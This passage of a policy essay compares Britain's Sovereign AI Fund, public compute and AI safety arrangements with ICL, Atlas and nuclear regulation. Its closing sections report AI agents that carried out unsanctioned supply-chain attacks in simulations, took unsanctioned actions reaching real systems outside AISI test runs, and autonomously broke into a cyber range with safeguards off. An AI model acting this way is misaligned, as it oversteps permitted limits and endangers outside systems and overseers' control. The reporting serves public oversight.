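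These numbers also affect how much difference the state can make. Fractile's other investors included CapitalG (Alphabet's growth fund) and the American venture firms Lightspeed and Redpoint, so it would probably have raised most of the money anyway. Critics at the fund's launch compared its cheques with the billions that American AI companies were raising, and Wise answered that sums of this size could still change a company's course. That is believable for a young firm like Callosum but much less so for Fractile. Research on British investment grants by Chiara Criscuolo and colleagues is consistent with this, since only the small firms in their study grew because of the money.

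Benn's Industrial Expansion Act excluded any project that could go ahead without state help. The fund looks for companies that private investors also want, so its choices should be better than those made under the Act, but its money will more often replace investment that was coming anyway.

### How the design differs from ICL

Adjusted for inflation, the fund is more than one and a half times as large as the support ICL received in 1968, but it has to divide its money among more than one recipient.

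| | ICL, 1968 | Sovereign AI Fund, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public money, in today's prices | About £340 million, mostly research grants | £560 million |
| Companies | One, after a merger | At least seven |
| State's share | 10.5 per cent | Not public |
| Who set the price | The government, which paid a third of what Plessey paid | Private investors in the same round |
| Who decided | Ministers, with the approval of the Commons | An investment committee |
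| Guaranteed sales | Large government computers, by single tender | None from the fund itself |

Spreading the money across companies limits the damage from any one mistake. If Callosum's software turns out badly, Ineffable's algorithms are unaffected. The fund also lets companies develop their own products, so none faces the compatibility problem that the merger created for ICL.

Private co-investors are a useful check because they lose their own money if they overpay. The check is weaker when they expect the state to help the company in other ways. Plessey bought into ICL knowing that a research grant was coming. Similarly, an investor who expects the government to place a large order with a chip company may pay more for its shares, so a high share price is not independent evidence that customers want the chips.

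Wise boasted of a week in which his team met a company's founders on Monday, checked the business on Tuesday, decided on Wednesday and celebrated on Thursday. He was answering venture capitalists who expected a government fund to be slow and bureaucratic. One day of checking is a reasonable risk on a £5 million stake in a small company, where the fund can lose only what it put in, but it would be too little before committing the state to a supplier.

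### Does "buying British" bring back the captive customer?

The government announced such a commitment in December 2026, when ministers promised to buy £146.8 million of hardware from Fractile, OLIX and a third chip company, Lumai (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support*, 2026). The chips will go into the AI Research Resource, the public computers that British researchers use. Narayan spoke of "building great British tech champions". Two days later, the Cabinet Office listed the orders under "Buying British" in *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026).

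The orders average £49 million a company, about five times the fund's largest usual investment. So the government now matters more to a chip designer as a customer than as a shareholder.

The policy has good arguments behind it. A new chip company has trouble finding its first buyer because nobody wants to depend on hardware that no one else has used. The Cambridge report argues that the government has concentrated on supplying money, computing power and research and has neglected demand. It cites Tract, an AI company that closed after two years because its founders considered the British market "too small, fragmented, and resistant to change". The report warns that without customers at home, British firms will move abroad or sell to foreign owners. It recommends that the government become an "anchor customer", a large and reliable early buyer whose orders help a firm win others.

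Government departments were an anchor customer for ICL too, buying its largest computers by single tender. They were captive because the people using a poor machine could not switch to another maker, whereas Japanese customers could.

On this test the chip orders look better than the ICL policy, though they carry some of the same risk. Three companies will compete for the government's next order, and Nvidia's chips will still run most of Britain's public AI computers, so researchers should be able to avoid a British chip that does not work well. But officials chose the hardware, and researchers will have to work with their choice, as they did with Alvey's Series 63. New AI chips also start with the same shortage of software, because programmers have spent years writing and tuning code for Nvidia's chips.

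Under the safest kind of early order, the government pays only for chips that meet a published standard of speed, cost and reliability, and researchers decide which machines to apply for. If few of them ask for the British chips, ministers should treat the low demand as evidence and not renew the order out of loyalty.

A smaller scheme follows these principles more closely. In August 2026 HM Treasury opened four contests for AI systems that public bodies could use, covering health service productivity, more efficient computing, military systems and the security of AI agents (*£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, 2026). Small firms can get some payment in advance, and winners keep the intellectual property so that they can sell to other customers. The contests are intended to back British companies, so the state may miss a better foreign product. But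 each contest starts from a public body's need, and winning a pilot does not entitle a firm to the contracts that follow.

The government both owns shares in Fractile and OLIX and buys their chips, and these roles conflict. David Price raised a similar doubt over ICL, about whether officials can advise impartially on a supplier the state partly owns. A stake of 0.2 per cent gives officials almost no financial reason to favour Fractile. They have a stronger political reason, because ministers have praised the company in public and would be embarrassed if its chips failed.

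### The argument for a national AI company

Supporters of a national AI company usually argue that it would give the country a say in how AI develops, protect its supply of AI, and bring in tax revenue. They also need to show that public money would produce benefits the country would not otherwise get, but they seldom defend this claim.

The first claim, which Liz Kendall calls a "seat at the global table", is that governments and rivals listen to a country whose firms they need. Matt Davies disputes this in *A Lost Decade?*, a 2024 study for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry. He calls independence through an AI race a "fantasy" because British AI companies depend on money and infrastructure from Silicon Valley. His main example is DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google has owned since 2014. It is the nearest thing Britain has to a national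 champion in AI. Davies reports that excluding DeepMind cuts Britain's share of citations in the 100 leading recent AI papers from 7.2 to 1.9 per cent.

Britain also has influence that does not depend on owning a company. The Cambridge report lists respected regulators, alliances and research among Britain's strengths, and the AI Security Institute tests models that American firms built. A national company can also reduce a government's freedom. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in resisting binding rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act, while Mistral, the leading French AI developer, was lobbying for lighter rules. French ministers had wider reasons for wanting less regulation, so Mistral may not have changed their minds. But a government that favours a national company gains a place in negotiations and also has that company's interests to represent there.

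The second claim is about security of supply. A foreign company can withdraw a model, change it or raise its price, and the Cambridge report points out that suppliers can do this remotely and immediately. If relations break down, a hospital keeps a foreign scanner it has bought but may lose a foreign AI service the next day.

This is the strongest of the three, but one British company would solve only part of the problem. Britain has no factory that can make the most advanced chips, so a British model would still run on chips made abroad, even if Fractile designed them in Bristol. ICL also ended up relying on foreign chips. In *James Wise*, an Anglofuturism interview, the fund's chair discussed why it takes 35 countries to produce a single token, one of the small pieces of text that a language model generates.

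The fund's more careful argument is that Britain should build a "sovereign edge" by becoming indispensable in a few areas, such as efficient computing and medical research, rather than try to make everything. A country that supplies something its suppliers need has a reason to expect fair treatment. This would work best if Britain were able and willing to cut off its exports in a dispute, which a government can do with export controls and without owning shares.

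A government can also protect itself more cheaply by having public bodies use models from several companies, or keep copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Open-weight models are usually some months behind the best models, but nobody can switch them off from abroad.

The third claim is that a national company would keep profits and taxes at home. If an AI company made £1 billion of taxable profit in Britain, it would owe £250 million at the main rate of corporation tax. If it paid all the rest to its shareholders, a government with a 0.2 per cent stake would receive £1.5 million. The Treasury therefore gains far more from having successful companies in the country than from owning such a stake. Foreign-owned companies also pay British tax on their British profits, and DeepMind's staff in London pay income tax. British ownership makes more difference to where a company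 books its profits and puts its headquarters, which has some value but is hard to measure.

Britain's experience is most informative about the fourth claim, that the company would fail or leave without public money, and the evidence is mixed. Inmos would not have existed without the state, but state help never brought ICL close to IBM. A trillion-pound AI company would need far more capital than a small state stake can supply. If private investors will provide that capital, the state adds little, and if they will not, ministers should ask why before investing public money.

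Davies also criticised governments for judging success by the number of AI start-ups or "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, without saying what kind of AI industry would benefit the public. The fund, created two years later, has addressed one of his complaints, that ministers never took public stakes in important companies, but its website still advertises Britain's 180 unicorns. Its five priority areas answer his criticism better, because they include health and the testing of AI systems, where the public would gain directly if the products worked.

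### Intel and Mistral

The United States has gone much further. In August 2025 the chip maker Intel announced that the government would take 9.9 per cent of the company for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet handed over. The government paid $20.47 a share, when the market price was $24.80.

The Intel deal looks a lot like ICL's in 1968, including the size of the stake and the discount. The American government gave up more control than Britain had, since it took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It also got more for its grants, because Intel had to give shares in return for money it had expected to keep, while ICL never had to repay its research grants.

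The US government can also buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share if the company stops owning a majority of its chip factories. This makes it more expensive for Intel to sell the factories, which are the part of the company Washington cares about. It is a weaker protection than the golden share that British ministers declined to keep in Inmos.

State ownership can make it harder for a company to export, however. Intel warned its investors that the US government's stake might hurt its sales abroad, which made up about three-quarters of its revenue. Foreign customers could be just as suspicious of a British AI company that is partly owned by the state.

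France has stayed closer to the British model. Bpifrance, its public investment bank, owns a small part of Mistral. When Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, €1.3 billion came from ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips, in return for a stake of about 11 per cent. France now has a well-funded AI developer without the state paying for most of it, but the largest outside influence on that developer is a foreign company.

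### What the record suggests the fund should do

When the fund buys a stake, it should decide how it will eventually sell it. The best price for the taxpayer will often come from a foreign buyer, but selling abroad may defeat the aim of keeping the company in Britain. Ministers faced this choice with Inmos. They chose a British buyer over AT&T, and that buyer sold the company abroad five years later.

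A tiny shareholding would not let the government stop such a sale, but the National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets it block takeovers on security grounds whether or not it owns any shares. The fund could therefore sell for the best price in ordinary cases, and the government could use the Act to block the few dangerous sales. The fund should also keep some money for second rounds of investment, which Inmos badly needed and did not get.

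The fund should keep supporting competing companies. It already backs two rival chip designers, and the government has placed orders with a third. If one gets into trouble, officials should resist pressure to merge it with a rival. Ministers in the 1960s found a merger most attractive at that point. If only one British firm is left, users need to be free to buy foreign products.

Companies should also compete fairly for the fund's own money. A fund that hires experienced investors will sometimes consider companies in which they or their former firms already have an interest, and public money can raise the value of that interest. Sovereign AI explained in its *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) that its managing partner won her job in a five-stage competition among more than 60 candidates, and that ministers were not involved. A fair appointment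 does not ensure fair investments, and the reactor contest at Dungeness showed the danger of letting an interested party help to judge. The fund should publish each case in which a manager or committee member had an earlier interest in a company it considered, and confirm that the person took no part in the decision.

Finally, it should publish an evaluation that could show the fund has failed. Narayan promised to assess the fund by how well it grows companies and keeps them in Britain, how much private capital it attracts, and whether it strengthens the wider industry. Private capital is easy to count, but the total doesn't show how much of it the fund attracted. Fractile's round would add hundreds of millions of pounds even if every private investor in it would have invested the same amount without the state.

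A fairer test would compare the companies that only just won support with those that only just missed it, since the two groups should be similar in other ways. The fund has plenty of applicants to compare. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications for computing time in the first three months. But with so few winners, the comparison could detect only a large effect. It would also take about ten years, which is how long young companies need to succeed or fail, and nobody followed Alvey for that long.

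The fund would also have to reveal what it paid. Keeping a price secret makes sense while a company is negotiating with other investors, but not for ever. Commercial secrecy is one reason nobody can say what Inmos cost the public.

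## Should a government own the computing power its AI researchers use?

A government should own enough computing power for academic research and safety testing, but it should not try to own enough to train frontier models. A public computer is good value if researchers keep it busy, and a foreign supplier cannot suddenly withdraw it. But it becomes outdated within a few years, and a medium-sized state cannot replace its machines as fast as the largest technology companies do. Britain faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when a large computer cost more than a large jet airliner, according to Lord Bowden (Hansard, House of Lords, 2 March 1966).

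### Two Atlas computers

Ferranti and Manchester University developed the Atlas. *Celebrating 50 Years of Computing at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory* (Marshall, 2015) calls it the most powerful general-purpose computer in the world in 1964. Ferranti built three full-size machines. Manchester kept one, the University of London bought another, and the third went to Chilton, south of Oxford. Taxpayers paid for all of the Chilton machine but only part of the London one, and researchers fared very differently at the two sites.

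The Chilton Atlas began with a 1961 request from Harwell, the Atomic Energy Authority's research centre, which wanted half the £3.5 million machine's time for the Authority's own sites. The Minister of Science approved the purchase but gave the job of running the machine to the National Institute for Research in Nuclear Science, which owned the nearby Rutherford Laboratory. *Summary*, a set of notes on British computing in 1962, records that the time was split equally between Harwell, the institute, and a third group of universities and government organisations. This split kept Harwell, the biggest user, from crowding out the others.

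Universities paid nothing to use the Atlas Computer Laboratory. A researcher described the job on a form, estimated how many minutes a month it would need, and took the form to the university's Atlas representative, usually the director of its computing centre. Once the representative had signed, the laboratory issued a job number that only that researcher could use. The laboratory could hold up a project that ran over its estimate. According to its *Users' Handbook* (1969), government laboratories paid cost price and industry could buy spare hours at the commercial rate. About 100 staff ran the machine, wrote its basic software, punched users' programs onto cards and taught programming.

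The London machine cost about £2.1 million, including its building. British Petroleum (BP) paid £625,000 in advance for a quarter of the time, and the University Grants Committee, which distributed public money to universities, paid £617,000 for another quarter. The university's computer company had to sell the remaining half. The company's chairman, Lord Piercy, told the Lords that the machine would be useful for six and a half years, so the company had to recover about £327,000 a year before paying for staff or electricity. This write-off made up more than half the proper price of an hour on the machine.

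Academics soon wanted more than their quarter of the machine's time. In 1965 the company let them have extra hours without charging for the write-off, because it hoped the government would buy the unsold half for research. But in Hansard for 7 February 1967 the minister Goronwy Roberts confirmed that there would be no further grant, and that the academic share of the university's own computer would fall to 25 per cent as commercial sales grew. Selling hours to BP had caused no trouble, but ministers took more than two years of the machine's six-and-a-half-year life to decide how much academic time they wanted.

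The Chilton Atlas roughly doubled the computing power available to British universities. Lord Wynne-Jones, a chemist, told the Lords that his department used its university's computer more than any other department did, because it could now solve problems that had been beyond "the lifetime of a single individual". But he was describing an ordinary university machine, so his example supports giving every university a computer more than buying the biggest one.

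Ferranti gained much less. According to the University of Manchester, it sold only two full versions of the Atlas, and the project's main impact came from its new ideas. One was the "one-level store", which moved data automatically between fast and slow memory so that a programmer could treat them as one. Computer makers around the world later adopted the idea, now called virtual memory, and Ferranti's rivals benefited from it as much as British firms did.

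### What Flowers recommended

In 1965 the government's science and university advisers asked a group under Brian Flowers, the physicist who later commissioned Lighthill's report on AI, how much computing power researchers needed. Britain had been spending about £500,000 a year on university computers. Ministers accepted the group's programme, which would cost £20.5 million for universities, but spread it over six years instead of five. Even so, according to Hansard for 8 July 1966, they planned to spend about £3 million a year for the first three years, six times the earlier rate.

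Flowers also recommended large American computers for regional centres in London, Manchester and Edinburgh, which other universities would share. Frank Cousins, then Minister of Technology, accepted in Parliament on 15 February 1966 that British manufacturers could supply small and medium-sized machines but not some of the larger ones, which he hoped to encourage them to try (Hansard).

A new Computer Board for Universities and Research Councils, with Flowers as its first chairman, carried out the programme. It recommended what each university should buy, then checked that the university used and managed the machine properly. Under the terms of reference in Hansard for 3 August 1966, it had no say over the academic merits of the work. This was sensible, because people who can judge a computer's reliability can't necessarily judge which research is worth doing. The Board lasted until 1991.

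At first, universities rarely got American machines. A government list of their main computers, in Hansard for March 1967, has 53 entries, and IBM made six of them. Of the 16 major computers that universities installed between the Board's creation and April 1968, 14 were British (Hansard, 4 April 1968). The Science Research Council paid for a foreign computer only when no British one was suitable, and it always consulted Mintech first, a rule set out in Hansard for 26 November 1968. Alvey's managers later applied a similar preference to their own researchers.

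The largest machines were an exception. The government committed £2 million in 1967 to hiring a computer for London University. In 1972, six years after Flowers's report, London and Manchester each received the kind of American computer he had wanted, a Control Data 7600 about twenty times as powerful as an Atlas. The London centre's newsletter, ULCC (1972), announced "the long awaited 7600". A large ICL machine fed work to Manchester's 7600, and from 1974 Aberystwyth sent its heaviest jobs there by landline.

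The laboratory at Chilton did worse. Its staff saw the 7600 before its launch in 1967, but the government was keen to support ICL. In 1968 the laboratory ordered two ICL machines that together would have been about 12 times as powerful as its Atlas. A year later ICL abandoned the larger one. In 1971 Chilton received a machine twice as fast as the Atlas, plus a fifth of the time on a new IBM computer next door that was ten times as fast as the Atlas. Together they provided about four times the Atlas's power, a third of what Chilton had ordered. Buying British made the laboratory bear the risk of a product that ICL had not finished developing.

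The programme probably did little for British manufacturers either, because universities were small customers. Bowden told the Lords that manufacturers had sold £60 million worth of a single British model in less than a year, about three times what the whole six-year university programme would cost. Willmott, who worked under a member of the Flowers group, recalls in *Department of Computation* that one of the main problems the review revealed was manufacturers' limited capacity to supply so many machines at once.

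The preference did not create lasting loyalty either. In the year to March 1975 British makers won less than 27 per cent of orders for computers less powerful than an Atlas. The Education Secretary, Fred Mulley, took the figure to refer to universities and said that they bought abroad only when no suitable British machine was available (Hansard, 16 December 1975). Sir John Hall, a Conservative MP, replied that British makers of small computers were at least as good as foreign ones. If both statements had been true, universities would hardly have placed three-quarters of their orders abroad.

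### The AI Research Resource

The AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers, began in 2023 with a budget of £300 million. Dawn, at Cambridge, has just over 1,000 chips from the American company Intel. Isambard-AI, at Bristol, cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Researchers apply for time through UK Research and Innovation, the state research funder, rather than through their own university's computing director.

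The government rates Isambard-AI at 21 "AI exaflops", or 21 billion billion calculations a second. That figure counts low-precision arithmetic, which is fast and accurate enough for much AI work. On the standard supercomputer test, which uses far more precise numbers, the machine reached about 0.2 exaflops and ranked eleventh in the world in June 2025. The two measures differ a hundredfold, so it is easy to misjudge how Isambard-AI compares with Britain's other large project, at Edinburgh.

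In October 2023 the Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site of an £800 million computer, mainly for general science, that would pass one exaflop on the stricter test. Labour shelved it in August 2024, saying the Conservatives had never set aside the money, and also dropped a £500 million expansion of the AI Research Resource. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the computer. In June 2025 Labour revived the project with up to £750 million. Large public computers are easy to cancel because most of the cost falls in a few years and scientists do not yet depend on them.

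A month later the government promised up to £2 billion by 2030 in its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025). The money would pay for the Edinburgh machine and a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, to 420 AI exaflops. In January 2026 ministers announced £36 million to make the Cambridge site six times as powerful with chips from AMD, another American company. The chips that ministers ordered in December from Fractile, OLIX and Lumai will go to the Resource too.

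That December order carries the same risk as Chilton's order for ICL machines. The government would be safer if it set aside enough money to buy Nvidia or AMD chips in case any of the three firms delivers late.

### How far does a million hours go?

Sovereign AI's largest grants to start-ups are for a million GPU hours each. Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs, so it provides 130,752 GPU hours a day. A million hours is about seven and a half days of the whole machine.

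The table compares that grant with three training runs. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek published their own figures. The research group Epoch AI estimated the figure for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The chips differ somewhat, so the comparisons are approximate.

| Use | GPU hours | Time on the whole of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Sovereign AI grant | 1 million | 7.6 days |
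| DeepSeek-V3, final training run, 2024 | 2.8 million | 3 weeks |
| Llama 3.1, largest version, 2024 | 30.8 million | 8 months |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 246 million | 5 years |

A start-up with the largest grant could do serious work on a small or specialised model but could not come near the frontier, because training Grok 4 took about 250 times as much computing power as the grant provides. If the computing power used for training has kept growing at least fourfold a year, as Liz Kendall said, training a frontier model a year after Grok 4 would occupy Isambard-AI for twenty years. These figures exclude the failed runs and experiments before the final training run, which together can use more computing power than the final run.

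### Why Britain cannot match the companies

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is up to $740 billion, although some of it is for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. The £2 billion in Britain's roadmap is worth about $2.7 billion, which the four companies would spend in about 32 hours at that rate.

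Amazon's planned spending alone is more than twice Britain's annual defence budget. A government could in principle borrow enough to compete for a year, but it would have to borrow again the next year because models fall behind quickly. Companies spend this much because they hope to recover the money from hundreds of millions of users. A state laboratory would have to win customers from those companies or cover its losses for as long as it kept competing.

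Academic research needs far less computing, partly because researchers can learn a lot from small models. They can train one model in several ways and compare the results, which would be far too expensive at the frontier. DeepSeek's three-week training run shows that a public machine could train a whole model of that size, if a funder is willing to give one team the entire machine for that long.

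Safety testing usually needs even less computing power, because testers run a finished model instead of training one. Suppose the AI Security Institute gives a model 1,000 tasks, runs each one ten times, and uses eight GPUs for an hour per attempt. That takes 80,000 GPU hours, or about fifteen hours on all of Isambard-AI. The model's owner may also insist on running it on its own computers, and then the testers need the company's permission more than they need GPUs.

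Some safety work is more expensive. A method that makes a small model more honest may fail on a much larger one, and the only sure way to find out is to try it. Researchers studying how dangerous behaviour develops during training also have to do some training themselves. For this work, the best a medium-sized state can do is get access to the companies' models.

### Own, rent or require access

The government can own computers, rent time on someone else's, or require companies that build data centres in Britain to give researchers a share of their computing power. Most of the debate concerns cost and control.

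| | Own | Rent | Require access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the state | Large and early, then low for each hour of use | Steady, with the owner's profit in the price | Little cash, but the state gives up something else in the bargain |
| Ageing | The state keeps the old chips | The state can move to newer ones | Depends on the contract |
| Control | The state decides who uses them and for what | The owner can raise prices or withdraw | The owner runs the machines |
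| Foreign chips | Needed for each new machine | Needed all the time | Needed all the time |

#### Owning

The case for government ownership is strongest when the machine is heavily used. At Sovereign AI's valuation of about £4.70 a GPU hour, a year of Isambard-AI at full capacity would be worth about £220 million, almost exactly what the machine cost. Electricity and staff cost extra, and commercial prices can be much lower. But even at £2 an hour, a fully used machine would recover its purchase price in less than two and a half years.

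A machine is much worse value if it is often idle. If researchers used only half of Isambard-AI's hours, and could have rented the same chips for £2 an hour each, the state would need nearly five years to recover the purchase price. Large cloud companies usually write off their servers over about five or six years, not much less than Piercy allowed for the London Atlas. A government can limit the problem by buying in stages, so that it always has some recent machines, and by letting researchers use each other's sites.

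Ownership also makes it easier to do sensitive work. The AI Security Institute might want to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and it may not want a cloud company to see how it runs the test. A government that owns the computers can also put its own computing jobs first in an emergency, if the rules say so in advance.

#### Renting

Renting computing power suits work that comes in bursts, such as a few weeks of heavy testing before a company releases a new model. It also lets researchers use newer chips than public machines have. A university that rents does not have to wait for a building to be finished, and it can leave if the service is poor.

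The Flowers report suggested renting very large computers for similar reasons. By early 1966 IBM was reportedly insisting that customers buy its large machines, so renting depended on what the supplier chose to offer, though London hired a computer the following year. A government can reduce this risk by signing contracts with several companies and reserving some hours in advance, but it pays for any reserved hours it does not use.

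#### Requiring access

In London, BP gave the university money at the start in return for a quarter of the time on its computer. The state could also offer a data centre company something valuable at the start, such as a quicker connection to the electricity grid, in return for a small share of the time on its computers.

Five per cent of a data centre with 100,000 chips would be 5,000 chips, nearly as many as Isambard-AI has, and they would probably be newer. The company would still pass on the cost, perhaps by asking for a larger discount on power, and it might build elsewhere if Britain asked for too much. But the state would avoid paying £225 million up front.

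Planning permission is a poor place to attach this condition. In England, a planning authority can require a developer to provide something only if it is needed to make the development acceptable, relates directly to it and is fair in scale. A local road passes that test, but free computing for a distant university might not. The government has more freedom to set terms when it offers extra help, as it already does with planning and power for data centres in its AI Growth Zones. It could make a share of computing time one of those terms.

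The contract would have to specify which chips the researchers get and when. Otherwise a company could meet its obligation by offering only its oldest chips at night. The contract should also cover what happens if the company is sold.

#### Dependence on foreign chips

None of the three would free Britain from foreign chips. In 1983 one of the Rutherford Laboratory's central computers had a British name, the Atlas 10, but used Japanese technology. It came from a deal in which ICL sold Fujitsu's processors, according to *Central Computing*, a history of those machines.

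If the United States stopped exporting advanced chips to Britain, an American cloud company might have to cut off its British customers within days. Isambard-AI would keep running, though spare parts would slowly become scarcer. Owning a machine would give researchers a few years to find another supplier.

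## What can a government do itself about the safety of frontier AI?

A government can test frontier models, pay for safety research and strengthen its own defences. In Britain, however, officials see a company's unreleased model only if the company agrees, and they have no general power to stop a release. The records of Mintech, ICL and Alvey are useful on institutions, especially on what happens when a state promotes a technology and also has to judge it. They are not evidence of which safety measures work, because none of the three aimed to make a technology safe.

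### Is the nuclear inspectorate a closer model?

Britain did once create a body to keep an advanced technology safe. In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire and released radioactive material over a wide area. The reactor belonged to the Atomic Energy Authority, which was using it to make material for nuclear weapons. The fire prompted Parliament to pass an Act two years later that required a licence for every commercial reactor, and the Ministry of Power appointed inspectors to enforce it. The Act exempted the Authority, and the inspectors did not license its sites until 1990.

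The table compares the inspectorate with the AI Security Institute (AISI).

| | Nuclear inspectorate | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An Act of 1959 | None of its own |
| Seeing the technology | Operators must supply evidence to get a licence | Developers choose whether to give access |
| Stopping it | Inspectors can refuse a licence or order a shutdown | No such power |
| Who pays | Mostly the operators, through fees | Mostly taxpayers |

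Under licensing, the operator has to prove that its plant is safe. It writes a "safety case", a documented argument that the plant can withstand faults, and inspectors check it for flaws. AISI has to find dangers itself, sometimes in the few days before a release. In 1991 Nuclear Electric shut down the Trawsfynydd power station in Wales while inspectors questioned whether its ageing steel pressure vessel was still strong enough, and the station never reopened. If AISI raised an equally serious doubt about a model, the developer could still release it.

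The inspectorate's methods are harder to copy than its powers. Its engineers could measure temperature, pressure and radiation, and they broadly knew which accident they were trying to prevent, whereas the risks of a general-purpose model depend on who uses it and for what. A reactor also stays in one place, so an inspector can have it turned off, but once a company publishes an open-weight model, anyone may have a copy and nobody can recall them all.

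*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's AI rules. The nuclear inspectorate has had several of the missing powers for decades, such as a legal right to see the technology and a power to stop it. The first gap is that Britain has not defined the harms it wants to prevent or the risks it would accept. Ministers would have to settle that before licensing could work, because inspectors need a standard for refusing a licence.

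### How AISI gets to see a model

Ministers created what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023 out of a taskforce with an initial £100 million. When they renamed it in February 2025, they also narrowed its work to security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. The institute described this as a "clearer, more focused remit".

Staff at the AI Security Institute measure whether a model can do dangerous things, how easily users can get round its safeguards, and how it behaves when it acts by itself. In September 2026, for example, the institute reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) called the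 institute's testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world.

Developers choose whether to give the government access to their models. Leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 that governments should be able to test models before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that by the following year a Commons committee had found that some developers had not given the institute this access. MPs wanted the government to name those developers.

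Ministers still do not publish a list of the models the institute has tested. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked whether it had seen the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had seen Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it tests (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). A voluntary system relies on reputation to discourage companies from refusing tests, and secrecy weakens that pressure because outsiders can't tell who has refused.

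Developers have reasons to cooperate. They get skilled testers at little cost, and AISI tells them about weaknesses they can fix before release. They may also hope that good behaviour will make new laws seem unnecessary. But none of these reasons is strong for a company that is in a hurry and expects a bad result, and the public most needs someone to examine companies like that.

On the same day, Narayan answered a question about what the government could do to delay or ban a model that AISI thought might help people make weapons of mass destruction. He said AI should be regulated at the point of use, and pointed to the laws covering particular sectors (Parallel Parliament). Those laws can be used to punish a hospital or a bank that uses a model badly, but they do much less about someone secretly using one to build a weapon.

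The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, wants a dedicated regulator that could demand access, set conditions for release and step in when harm appears. It praised AISI's technical skill but thought AISI's findings did not lead to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds made a similar complaint in the Commons in May, saying that AISI's testing had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images (Westminster Brief). That harm lies largely outside AISI's narrow remit, so more testing of the present kind might not have prevented it.

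*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers as struggling to agree on how strict AI rules should be and which risks they should cover. Narayan has defended the voluntary system but has not ruled out legally requiring tests before release. In October the government also announced changes to legislation and a new way of responding to incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

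Testing creates risks too. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 of AISI's own test runs and reached real systems outside the test, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, published an incident report, and had tightened its test security by October. Giving outside testers access to a model can also give spies or criminals a new route to it, a danger that the British defence think tank RUSI (2026) has analysed. If Parliament gives AISI a right to see every frontier model, it should also appoint someone to check how AISI looks after them.

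### The Zero Energy test

AISI's most striking recent result came from Zero Energy, a "cyber range", or simulated computer network that a model attacks by itself. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the government's cyber defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reviewed the design. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether models could find their own way into a network with no deliberately planted weakness.

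In a simulated range called The Last Ones, an attacker had to complete 32 steps, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. Later that year two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a much harder range, the first time AISI used it.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
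|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the headline is the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50.

Twelve successes in a row are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra did not just get lucky, because a model with a true success rate below 78 per cent would manage this less than one time in twenty. Besides trying known tricks, the models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

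Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes important limits of the test. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version. No security team was watching the network, so the result does not show whether the models could avoid detection. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI also set the network up wrongly, which gave the models more initial access than it had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting past the outer defences.

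Other conditions may have led AISI to underestimate the models, and it calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". It had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and a longer test could have revealed more. It thought GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a few days after the tests, with tighter limits on risky cybersecurity help and extra checks on people who wanted wider access. It had already put both Astra models in its top category of cyber risk, "Critical". AISI agreed with the rating, but the public did not see its findings until 1 December, after the release. The NCSC responded with advice to defenders. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress in frontier AI changes the risks for every organisation.

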